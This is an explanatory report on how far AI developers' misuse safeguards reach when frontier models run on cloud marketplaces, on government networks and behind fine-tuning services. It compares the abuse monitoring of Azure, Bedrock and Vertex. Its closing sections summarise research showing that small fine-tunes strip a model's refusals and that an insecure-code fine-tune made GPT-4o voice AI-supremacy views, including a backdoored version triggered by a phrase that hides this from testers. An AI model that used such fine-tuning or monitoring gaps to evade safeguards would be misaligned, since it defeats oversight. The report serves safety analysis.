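# Frontier AI Models on Cloud Marketplaces, in Government and Behind Fine-Tuning Services: How Far Developers' Safeguards Reach

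## How frontier models reach users outside the developer's own service

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They run their own services, such as Anthropic's Claude app, but many customers instead rent the model from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, use it on a government network, or pay for a copy that the provider trains further on their data. Developers built most of their protections against misuse for their own servers. On other servers, a given protection may be missing, weaker or run by someone other than the developer.

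### Policies and layers of safeguards

Developers publish both safety frameworks and usage policies. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. It typically describes a capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and the protections the developer should have in place before releasing a model with that capability. A usage policy tells customers what they may do with the models. A customer who asks Claude for malware breaks the usage policy. The safety framework applies if a new model becomes so good at writing malware that ordinary precautions no longer suffice.

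A deployment safeguard is any measure that limits misuse of a released model, and developers combine several of them. Anthropic gives a fairly full description of its own safeguards in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

The innermost layer of safeguards is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code or fraudulent content. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

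A real-time classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers as they pass and can block them. Anthropic builds its classifiers by prompting Claude models or training them further, and runs several at once, each to detect one type of harm. When a classifier detects what looks like an attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's system can add instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that the model reads before the user's words) to steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether. Running the classifiers is expensive because they have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic has to limit both the computing costs and the number of harmless requests that the classifiers flag.

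Offline monitoring analyses stored requests and answers afterwards and can find patterns that no single exchange shows. For example, a hundred accounts that each ask for a few political comments may together be an influence operation, even though each looks innocent on its own. Anthropic's method for such cases, hierarchical summarisation, condenses each interaction into a summary and then analyses the summaries together. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity, compare their findings with outside reports, and follow hacker forums. Most of this work depends on stored records, so it cannot be done under zero data retention, where the provider does not store requests and answers after returning the answer.

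Safeguards also include account checks and enforcement, such as blocking fraudulent sign-ups, warning customers and closing accounts. Enforcement can also be narrower than a ban. Before releasing its computer use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in testing that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. It built new detection methods and made it possible to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

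The last layer is rapid repair after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. Repairs have to be fast because anyone can copy a prompt that works. The developer has to learn of the jailbreak, perhaps from its logs or from an outsider it pays to report flaws, then reproduce it, adjust the classifier or the model, and deploy the fix to every copy in use.

A safeguard can be closely tied to a particular service. Anthropic says it compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material on its first-party products, meaning the apps and interfaces it operates itself. A cloud company may well run a similar check on its own platform, but that check would be separate from Anthropic's.

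### The developer's own API and the cloud marketplaces

The simplest arrangement is the developer's own API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends text to the developer's servers and gets an answer back. The developer holds the weights, sees each request and which account sent it, and can change any layer of its safeguards within hours.

A cloud marketplace is a cloud provider's service through which customers use other companies' models. The main ones are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry on Azure, and Google's Agent Platform, which took over the functions of the older Vertex AI (ITPro, *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*). Customers don't need to set up any machines. Google Cloud, for example, offers its partners' models as a managed API, and requests go to Google's addresses. The appeal is mostly commercial.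 A bank or hospital that already keeps its data with Amazon gets one bill and one set of passwords and security rules, and it can often count its use of the model towards money it has already committed to spend.

In the simplest version of this arrangement, the cloud provider does nearly everything the developer does on its own API. For the Google-managed form of Claude, Google sets the quotas and bills the customer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* explains that Google is also the data processor, the company that handles the customer's text on the customer's behalf. The model then runs on a third party's servers, where the safeguards may differ from the developer's own. Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, each wrote abuse-monitoring rules for their platforms.

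### When the developer runs the marketplace offer

A model's presence on a marketplace does not show who operates it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells Claude in two forms with confusingly similar names. *Claude Platform on AWS*, a mid-2026 page of Anthropic's developer documentation, compares the two and makes the difference clear.

AWS runs Claude in Amazon Bedrock. It operates the inference stack (the systems that run the model to produce answers), manages the rate limits and is the only data processor. Anthropic does not retain the requests or the answers, and AWS assures Bedrock customers that it does not share their data with Anthropic or any third party. Anthropic's analysts therefore normally have no stored Bedrock conversations to summarise or search, though Claude Fable 5 became an exception in mid-2026.

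Customers of Claude Platform on AWS, whose launch InfoQ (2026) covered in May, sign in with their AWS credentials and pay through AWS, but their requests go to infrastructure that Anthropic manages outside Amazon's boundary. Anthropic sets the rate limits and applies the retention policy of its direct API, with zero data retention available only on request. Signing up creates a new Anthropic organisation for the customer and binds it to Anthropic's Commercial Terms and Usage Policy. AWS's guide to the service adds AWS's service terms and describes both companies as independent data processors, whereas Anthropic describes Amazon's role as limited to billing and identity data. For misuse monitoring, the product is much closer to Anthropic's own API than to Bedrock.

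Anthropic steers customers with the most sensitive work to Bedrock, although it sees less there than in any other form of access. These customers want AWS as their only data processor, have health data, or need FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5. FedRAMP High is the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services, and IL4 and IL5 are Defense Department levels for sensitive unclassified work.

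Anthropic also says that the two products draw on separate capacity, and that a customer can run work on both and switch if one fails. Such a customer can have an AWS identity on Bedrock and an Anthropic organisation on the other service. Closing the Anthropic organisation does not by itself close the AWS identity, so the companies would have to tell each other for a closure to apply to both.

Microsoft's marketplace follows the developer-run model. Claude in Foundry is available on either Azure's or Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor even for the version on Azure. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that automatic safeguards can flag content on the Azure-hosted version for review by Anthropic's Trust and Safety staff, so some customer text may leave Azure. Someone who works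 with Dutch financial firms wrote on Reddit that a large Dutch bank forbids Claude on Foundry over its handling of data. This is a single anonymous remark, but the conflict is real, since regulated customers may want to block the same data sharing that lets a developer learn of abuse.

Google introduced a similar choice. *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced on 23 October that an Anthropic-managed version of Claude was generally available alongside the Google-managed one.

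### Government networks and fine-tuning services

Some government use differs little from commercial use. Google Cloud advertises FedRAMP High compliance for Claude on its platform, and Anthropic's *Claude for Government is now generally available* announced the company's own product. But governments also use air-gapped networks, which have no internet connection, for classified work. Someone has to bring the weights in and install them on servers inside the network. After that, the developer's outside systems cannot monitor requests, match accounts against known abusers or send corrected classifiers. Staff inside can still run classifiers and keep logs, since neither needs an internet connection, but the alerts stay inside and each update has to be brought in the same way as the original weights. The developer still directly controls only the contract and whatever help its own cleared employees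 give on site.

In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, typically questions with the desired answers, and the provider trains a copy of the model further on them. The customer never receives this copy, which stays on the provider's servers, but can send requests to it as to any other model. The provider may be the developer or a cloud company; AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) mentions fine-tuning among Bedrock's services. Because the provider still runs the servers, it can screen the uploaded examples, test the finished copy and put classifiers in front of it. It has good reason to do so because further training can remove the model's refusals.

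The table below shows how control is usually divided, with the two kinds of marketplace offer in separate rows. Contracts vary, especially in government work.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the classifiers | Who stores the logs | Who can ban a user | Who sets the permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless the customer has zero data retention | Developer | Developer, in its usage policy |
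| Marketplace offer run by the developer (Claude Platform on AWS) | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless the customer has zero data retention | Developer; the cloud provider can close the cloud account | Developer, alongside the cloud provider's service terms |
| Marketplace offer run by the cloud provider (Claude on Bedrock) | Cloud provider, as a copy on its servers | Cloud provider, including any that the developer supplies | Cloud provider or customer, if anyone | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, together with the developer's terms for the model |
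| Air-gapped government network | Operator of the network, as a copy | Operator, if it installs any | Operator | Operator or the agency | Developer and government, by contract |
| Fine-tuning service | Provider, including the customer's altered copy | Provider | Provider, which also receives the training examples | Provider | Provider, in its usage policy |

CloudTrail, the AWS service that records activity in a customer's account, can capture requests to Claude Platform on AWS, but the customer has to turn on the recording of individual model requests and pay extra for it. Anthropic says that turning it on gives neither AWS nor Anthropic any additional access to the content, and recommends that customers keep records of at least 30 days of their activity. Such a log helps a firm investigate its own employees but is much less useful when the customer is the abuser.

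### What travels with the weights

Refusal training is the only safeguard above that is part of the weights, so a copy of the weights includes the learned refusals at the strength they had when copied. Everything else needs a working system around the model. A classifier can be copied as a second set of weights, but someone has to install it, pay for the computing and decide what happens when it flags something. Offline monitoring needs stored text and people with permission to read it. A ban needs an operator who knows who the customer is. Fixing jailbreaks requires that reports of them reach the developer and that new versions reach every host. The usage policy applies only as a contract, which can bind a customer anywhere in the world, but a breach has consequences only if someone notices it.

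Safeguard parity, meaning that a model has equally strong safeguards on every service that offers it, is harder to deliver than equal capability. In *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, Anthropic tells customers that regional deployments on all three big clouds give them the same models with the same intelligence and performance, though some advanced features differ. Anthropic can promise this because capability is in the weights. It gives no similar assurance there about classifiers or monitoring.

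### How widely developers now sell this way

Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), an account of the company's stock-market filing. That is about $7.8 billion of the half-year's $16.3 billion. EconoTimes doesn't separate services that Anthropic runs from those that the clouds run, so the share of traffic outside Anthropic's own monitoring may be considerably smaller than 48%.

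OpenAI came to multiple clouds later because of its contract with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider four years later. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) recounts that the companies dropped that exclusivity in January 2025 but kept the exclusivity clause on OpenAI's API. That clause ended on 27 April 2026. Under the amended agreement, published that day (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud, though they still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that, in return for giving up its exclusive right to sell the models, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI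 a share of the revenue from those it resells.

The next day OpenAI (2026) put GPT-5.5, then its best model, on Bedrock in limited preview, together with its coding agent Codex. Bedrock processes all customer data when Codex runs this way. Google followed in October with a private preview of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for selected businesses. *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) noted that OpenAI could now reach customers of all three major US clouds, including those run by some of its fiercest AI rivals. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google Cloud processes the requests and plans to add zero data retention. By 20 November OpenAI had also opened an offer on Oracle's marketplace, according to *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* (Haranas, 2026).

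A single model may therefore be running at once on its developer's servers, on two or three cloud platforms under those companies' rules, and as a customer's altered copy, with different people monitoring each. Which of the developer's safeguards carried over to each place, and who can check?

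## Cloud platforms take over abuse monitoring, 2023 to 2025

When a cloud provider runs another company's model, nobody looks for misuse unless the provider does. Microsoft, Amazon and Google handled this differently. Microsoft kept every request for up to a month unless it had exempted the customer. Amazon kept no requests. Google kept only requests that had already raised suspicion, and it exempted customers who paid by invoice.

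### How Azure monitored OpenAI's models

Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. According to the late 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft hosted the models itself and the service did not interact with ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. Customers' prompts and completions (the model's answers) were not available to OpenAI, so Microsoft was responsible for all monitoring.

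Monitoring began with a real-time content filter. Classifiers examined each prompt and answer, sorted harmful content into categories and gave it a severity level. The service then filtered out content above a configured threshold. The classifiers kept no copy of the text, but their results went to a second system that tracked each customer's behaviour over time.

In mid-2025, Microsoft said this second system's algorithms scored how often harmful content appeared in a customer's traffic, how severe it was and whether it looked deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts raised the score because they suggested intent. A fiction-writing app whose users occasionally triggered the violence filter would probably score low, while an account that repeatedly tried jailbreaks would score high even if most failed.

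Microsoft stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, including those that no classifier had flagged, so that it could look back at suspicious traffic. It kept a separate store in each region where it offered the service. Staff could open only flagged items, which they retrieved one by one by request number, from secure workstations, after a team manager had approved the access. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers were also located there.

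By mid-2025 a language model did much of the reviewing. Microsoft said that flagged prompts "might be sampled for review" by a model that kept no copy, and that employees reviewed prompts when the automated review was not confident enough or not available. This let Microsoft check more traffic with fewer people reading customers' text. But because flagged prompts were sampled, some may never have been reviewed, and Microsoft did not say how many were.

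Once the review had confirmed enough abusive behaviour, Microsoft emailed the customer, meaning whoever held the Azure account. Most customers got a chance to explain themselves or fix the problem. If they did nothing, or if the abuse was severe or kept recurring, Microsoft could suspend or end their access. A company that ran a chatbot for a million people would have to work out for itself which of its users was responsible.

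### Switching Azure's monitoring off

In late 2024, Microsoft let managed customers, broadly those with their own Microsoft account team, apply for "modified abuse monitoring" if they met additional criteria and attested to specific uses. Microsoft meant it for sensitive, confidential or legally regulated data where harmful outputs and misuse were unlikely. A hospital that summarises patient notes fits that description well, unlike an anonymous public chatbot.

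After approval, Microsoft stored no prompts or answers from the customer's subscription for abuse monitoring, so human review stopped. The customer could verify this in the Azure portal, where the "ContentLogging" property was set to "false". Azure still stored files and message histories if the customer used features that save them.

Automated detection continued, and Microsoft could still send notices, but it warned that without human review "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate." A pattern score alone can't easily distinguish a police unit that analyses extremist posts from someone who writes them, and it may miss a patient attacker who keeps each request mild. Microsoft advised exempted customers to be ready to answer its notices so that their service wouldn't be interrupted, which suggests that it expected some false alarms.

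The low-risk condition was the main protection in this arrangement, because Microsoft relied on the customer's description of its own use. In a 2026 version of its rules, Microsoft added that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off.

### Amazon Bedrock's automated checks

On Bedrock, customers didn't need an exemption. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in its August 2024 version, described the system as fully automated, with "no human review of, or access to, user inputs or model outputs." Classifiers looked for harmful content and labelled each finding with a type and a confidence level. AWS reserved the right to run them on its own Titan models and on other companies' models. It used the resulting figures to spot recurring behaviour, without storing the text they came from.

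AWS applied a stricter rule to images. It could check them for apparent child sexual abuse material, for instance by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. If it found a match, it blocked the request and could report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases.

AWS also kept model developers out of the systems where their models ran. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, each developer's models run in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter, and requests stay inside the AWS network. AWS later called its approach to data security on Bedrock "zero operator access", though by 2026 it had made exceptions for certain OpenAI and Anthropic models.

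This design could block a request and count how often an account triggered a classifier. But if AWS or a developer later built a better classifier, nobody could run it on earlier requests.

The lack of stored text also affected what happened after an alarm. Under the procedure in AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, the Trust & Safety team sends the customer an abuse report with a small sample of prompt IDs. The customer should acknowledge the report within 24 hours, examine its logs, look for a wider pattern and check for unauthorised access, since thieves sometimes use stolen cloud credentials. It then fixes the problem and reports back to AWS. A customer that believes it did nothing wrong should explain why and include example prompts where possible.

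But Bedrock's logging was off by default, so a customer that had never turned it on would receive a list of IDs with no text to match them to. Under the no-storage rule AWS had no copy either, so it would have to rely on its classifier scores and the customer's explanation. It could still suspend a customer that was unwilling or unable to comply with the rules.

### Vertex AI's rules for Google's own models

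On Vertex AI, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer of the Gemini models. In August 2025, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* described a process that began, like Azure's, with automated classifiers. Google logged prompts only if the classifiers detected suspicious activity that needed further investigation, and kept them for up to 30 days in the region the customer had chosen. Authorised employees could read the logged prompts and ask the customer for clarification. Google could suspend customers who ignored the problem or whose abuse was severe.

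From the start, Google logged prompts only for customers who were under its standard terms of service and did not have an invoiced billing account. Companies that paid by invoice were therefore exempt automatically, whatever they used the model for. The remaining customers could request an exemption through a form. On Azure, even a large company had to apply for an exemption and describe its use.

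A customer that wanted Google to store nothing had to take further steps. In October 2025 Google Cloud explained that Gemini cached inputs for up to 24 hours by default, to speed up later requests, and that the customer had to switch this off for each project. Customers who connected the model to Google Search had to accept 30 days of storage, which they could not disable. These features were unrelated to abuse monitoring, but a lawyer who had promised a client that no copy would exist still had to deal with them.

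The abuse rules covered only Google's own language models, so they did not specify who looked for misuse of Claude on the same platform. For its own models that it does not class as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI", Google Cloud raised the limit to 90 days in 2026 and exempted customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement.

The table sets the three platforms beside a developer's own API.

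| Service | Stored by default | Who could read it | How a customer could avoid storage | What reached the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Requests and answers | The developer's investigators | Ask for zero data retention | The text and the account behind it |
| Azure OpenAI Service, 2024 to 2025 | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Authorised Microsoft staff, for flagged items only | Apply for modified abuse monitoring | No prompts or answers |
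| Amazon Bedrock, 2024 | Nothing | Nobody at AWS or the developer | No action needed | Possibly anonymised classifier figures |
| Vertex AI, Google's own models, 2025 | Suspicious prompts, up to 30 days; cached inputs, up to 24 hours | Authorised Google staff, for flagged prompts | Pay by invoice or request an exemption; also switch off caching | Google is the developer |

### Why customers wanted less monitoring

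A customer can have good reasons for refusing to let anyone keep its prompts. Lesson (2026) described a typical case on Microsoft's support forum, in *How can I get a zero data retention agreement*. Lesson's platform processed property appraisals containing names, addresses and financial data. Its privacy policies and promises to customers required a service that kept prompts and answers only in memory while processing them.

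Microsoft acknowledged that some customers "don't have the right to permit" storage and human review. A law firm may owe its clients a duty of confidentiality that it can't waive. A manufacturer may worry about trade secrets in designs its engineers paste into prompts. During the thirty days that a copy exists, a hacker can steal it, a court can demand it, and an employee of another company may read it.

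Regional data stores and European reviewers helped customers that must keep data within a country or region. Azure's "Global" deployment option suited these customers less well because Microsoft could process their prompts anywhere it ran the model, although it kept stored data in their chosen region.

Cloud providers used privacy to sell their services. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* advertises the promise not to share text with model developers. Customers value that privacy, while monitoring mostly benefits people outside the contract, such as the targets of a phishing campaign. Cloud providers competing for business customers therefore had a commercial reason to store less customer text.

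The rules also confused the people they were meant for. A forum moderator whom Microsoft lists as external staff told Lesson that Azure had no public zero-retention plan and no setting to shorten the 30 days. Two days later a volunteer moderator replied that modified abuse monitoring was such a plan for customers who qualified, which matches Microsoft's documentation. Some eligible customers may have missed the exemption, while Bedrock's customers got the same result without filling in a form.

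### What the developers could learn

Azure's published abuse-monitoring process ran from Microsoft's classifiers to its reviewers and then to the customer, with no step for telling OpenAI. The two companies may have exchanged warnings privately, but a customer reading the rules would expect its prompts to stay with Microsoft.

AWS said it might compile anonymised classifier figures and share them with the companies whose models it hosted. Such figures are of limited use. If Anthropic learned that the share of Bedrock requests flagged for malicious code had doubled in a week, it could not tell from that figure whether a new jailbreak was circulating, one customer was misusing the model, or the classifier had started to misfire. Anthropic would need the prompts to find out, and the customer's name to act against a customer misusing the model.

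Developers still had other ways to find new jailbreaks. People often try the same prompt on several services, so a technique used on Bedrock might well turn up on Anthropic's own API, where Anthropic could study it and retrain the model. It was harder to find the people responsible, because an attacker who used only Bedrock would leave no record with Anthropic.

Bedrock customers still had to follow the developer's usage policy. AWS said it could ask them whether they were complying with a model developer's rules as well as its own, and could suspend those who failed to comply. Anthropic wrote the rules for Claude, but AWS decided whether a Bedrock customer had broken them, usually without anyone reading the conversation.

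Anthropic advised businesses that build on Claude to monitor for abuse themselves. On a help page, it suggested storing an ID with each request, requiring users to register, and warning or suspending those who repeatedly broke the rules. Firms that wanted to do more could screen every prompt with a moderation tool before it reached Claude and have staff review whatever the tool flagged. Anthropic also suggested that Bedrock customers activate a private S3 bucket (storage in their own Amazon account) and save prompts and answers there for their own evaluation.

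Such logs would restore much of what Bedrock's design left out. The customer could search old conversations, trace an abusive user and give AWS a proper answer to an abuse report. It could also choose how long to keep the records and who could open them, which met many of the privacy objections. A company with a public chatbot had good reason to take the advice, because it could lose access over its users' behaviour. But the advice was optional, and a small firm might lack the staff to read the logs and have little wish to pay for them.

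Anthropic also invited customers to send scrambled user IDs through its API so that it could pinpoint violations. Requests to Claude on Bedrock did not go through that API. If a Bedrock customer found serious abuse in its logs, Anthropic would learn of it only if the customer or AWS told it.

### The joint safety board and Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had also agreed to review some models before deployment. Microsoft (2023) described the process to the British government that October, ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or any downstream deployment, such as its use in a partner's product. A joint Deployment Safety Board conducted the reviews, which included work to discover what the model could do. Microsoft said the companies had set up the board's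 processes in 2021 and had applied them to several frontier models, including GPT-4.

Later reporting complicates the claim about GPT-4. Microsoft tested the still unreleased model in India without the joint board's approval, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. OpenAI's own board of directors, a separate body, was not told. One independent director learned of the test from an employee after a directors' meeting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attended without mentioning it.

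Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025) gives a similar account and adds that the test was GPT-4's first deployment outside OpenAI's controlled environment. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reports that the test lacked approval. Business Today and DeepLearning.AI both drew on a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, and the Journal's report covers the same events, so the three reports are not independent confirmations. Hagey relied on insiders, and the account is specific about who knew what.

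Microsoft gave its public explanation in February 2023, two years before Hagey's account appeared. Its new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, had just alarmed several journalists. A spokesperson told Semafor that Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That was too early for GPT-4, but the test could have moved to a newer model later, so the statement neither confirms nor rules out an unapproved GPT-4 trial in 2022.

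Regardless of which model was running, users in India had met the same behaviour before the worldwide launch. Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version had told a user named Gupta months before, "You cannot report me to anyone." A Microsoft executive first wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without a complaint of this kind, then acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, defended testing in public, saying that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is a reasonable argument for trials with real users, but Microsoft had overlooked a warning from its trials in India.

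According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about putting an early GPT-4 into Bing for the February launch, pointing to "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. Microsoft released the chatbot anyway. OpenAI's warning concerned the public launch, not the test in India, but the reports describe Microsoft going ahead on its own judgement in both cases.

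A decision inside OpenAI could also keep a model from reaching the joint board. Windows Central describes a screenshot, purportedly from the Slack messages of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, in which Altman said the legal team had decided that GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's review. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed this. Piedmont Exedra reported that in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing the model without a safety review and falsely telling others that it needed none. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, testified that if this was true, OpenAI's directors could not accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

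## Customer fine-tuning services, 2023 to 2026

The abuse monitoring on Azure and Bedrock covered requests to models whose refusals the developers had trained and tested. A customer who pays for fine-tuning gets a modified copy that may refuse less than the original, and how much less depends largely on the customer's data. OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, and within two months researchers had removed most of its refusals for less than twenty cents.

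### What the customer supplies

In supervised fine-tuning, the most common method, the customer uploads a text file in which each line holds one example conversation, typically a system prompt, a user's question and the answer the customer wants. *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Microsoft's guide for its Foundry platform, includes a sample file that trains a factual but sarcastic chatbot. A file must hold at least ten examples and stay under 512 MB. Microsoft recommends starting with 50 good examples and aiming for hundreds or thousands, because ten won't noticeably change the model's answers. Customers fine-tune models to get better results than prompts alone can give, or to make a small, cheap model good enough for one job.

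For direct preference optimisation, the customer supplies competing answers to the same question and marks the better one. For reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a grader that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock in December 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) describes graders that apply fixed rules, for instance to code or mathematics, and graders that are AI models, for more open-ended tasks such as following instructions. The grader determines which answers the model learns to give, so a reviewer who reads only the questions does not see what behaviour is being rewarded.

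Azure trains the copy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's large tables of weights, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction needs only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many, so training takes little compute. The effects of the developer's refusal training remain in W, but the correction can override them.

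Azure saves a working version of the model after each pass through the training data and keeps the last three for the customer to deploy. The customer can also fine-tune a tuned model again. In the customer's organisation, ordinary Foundry users may train a model but only owners may deploy it. Nobody outside the organisation can use the tuned model unless the customer offers it through its own product.

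Customers could fine-tune Claude only through Amazon. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* announced a preview in July 2024, and AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability on 1 November. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation. For each customer, Amazon trained a copy that only that customer could use.

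### Screening the data and testing the result

In 2025, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* described two checks that Azure ran on fine-tuning jobs for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini before anyone could use the resulting model. Before training, Azure scanned the training examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it found such content above a set severity, the job failed and the customer got a message naming the categories. After training, Azure held simulated conversations with the model and measured how often it produced content in the same categories. If the model scored above a threshold, the customer could not deploy it and was not charged for the training.

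Customers could not change the thresholds, even if Microsoft had let them adjust their ordinary content filters. This frustrated Ayala (2025), who posted *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* on Microsoft's support forum. Ayala's organisation needed violent examples to train a classifier, but the check reported 70 violent items and stopped the job. The organisation's existing approval to loosen the filters on a deployed model did not extend to training.

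OpenAI ran similar checks on its own service, and its customers had similar problems. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer trying to tune GPT-4.1 mini reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file for breaking its usage policies. The same file had worked with GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of its entries even at a very sensitive setting. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reused a dataset and settings that had previously produced a model that passed OpenAI's safety test, but the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had since rolled out an update to prevent this. These are individual complaints, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the rejected files were harmless, but they suggest that OpenAI tightened or changed its checks between models without telling customers what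 it would reject.

Azure applies the same filters and abuse monitoring to tuned models in use as to any other model, and customers can configure the filters. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also called for any fine-tuning product to filter data and test the tuned model automatically.

### Ten harmful examples, and none

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues tested how small amounts of fine-tuning affect a model's refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. They defined the harmfulness rate as the share of answers that received the worst score.

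GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 1.8% before fine-tuning, 88.8% after training on ten openly harmful examples, and 91.8% after training on a hundred. In a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the researchers put the cost at less than $0.20 and reported that the tuned models would write malware and hate speech on request.

Azure's minimum is also ten training examples, which Microsoft considers too few to matter. Ten examples can be too few to teach a model a new skill or style and still be enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo give harmful answers, because it could already produce them and the training only had to stop it from refusing.

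The same team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. The model's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 33.8% after training on Dolly. (The starting rates differ because the team used a different system prompt with each dataset.) The researchers suggested that the model partly forgets its earlier safety training, and that training on data that always rewards a helpful answer makes it less likely to refuse. A customer with no bad intentions could therefore end up with a chatbot that answers requests it should refuse.

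Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's live service, so their GPT-3.5 results describe a real product as it stood in autumn 2023. The results are weaker evidence about later years because OpenAI changed its checks afterwards. An automated test that asked the fine-tuned model for harmful content would probably have caught a harmful response rate near 90%. Whether it would have caught the models trained on Alpaca depends on the provider's threshold.

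### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) found a stranger effect. They tuned GPT-4o, again through OpenAI's service, on 6,000 short coding examples. In each one, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no violence, hate or politics.

The researchers then asked the tuned model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, arguing that AI should enslave humans, giving dangerous advice or praising dictators. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions, fixed in advance, the tuned model's rate was about 6%, so 20% is closer to a worst case than an average.

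Two comparisons help explain the cause. A model trained on secure code showed no such change, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a computer security class. The assistant's answers were identical in both insecure datasets, so only the request determined whether they implied that the assistant was helping a teacher or quietly harming the person who had asked for help.

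The tuned model still refused most openly harmful requests, whereas a GPT-4o that the team had trained to comply with them accepted far more. The tuned model might therefore have passed a safety test that counts refusals. In another experiment, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The broader misbehaviour then appeared almost only with that phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have seen a normal model.

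The training ran on a commercial service in 2025, and OpenAI's screening at the time did not stop it. The open-ended questions are a weaker guide to harm in practice, since few customers ask a coding assistant what it thinks of humanity. The effect also varied between models and was much weaker in some smaller ones.

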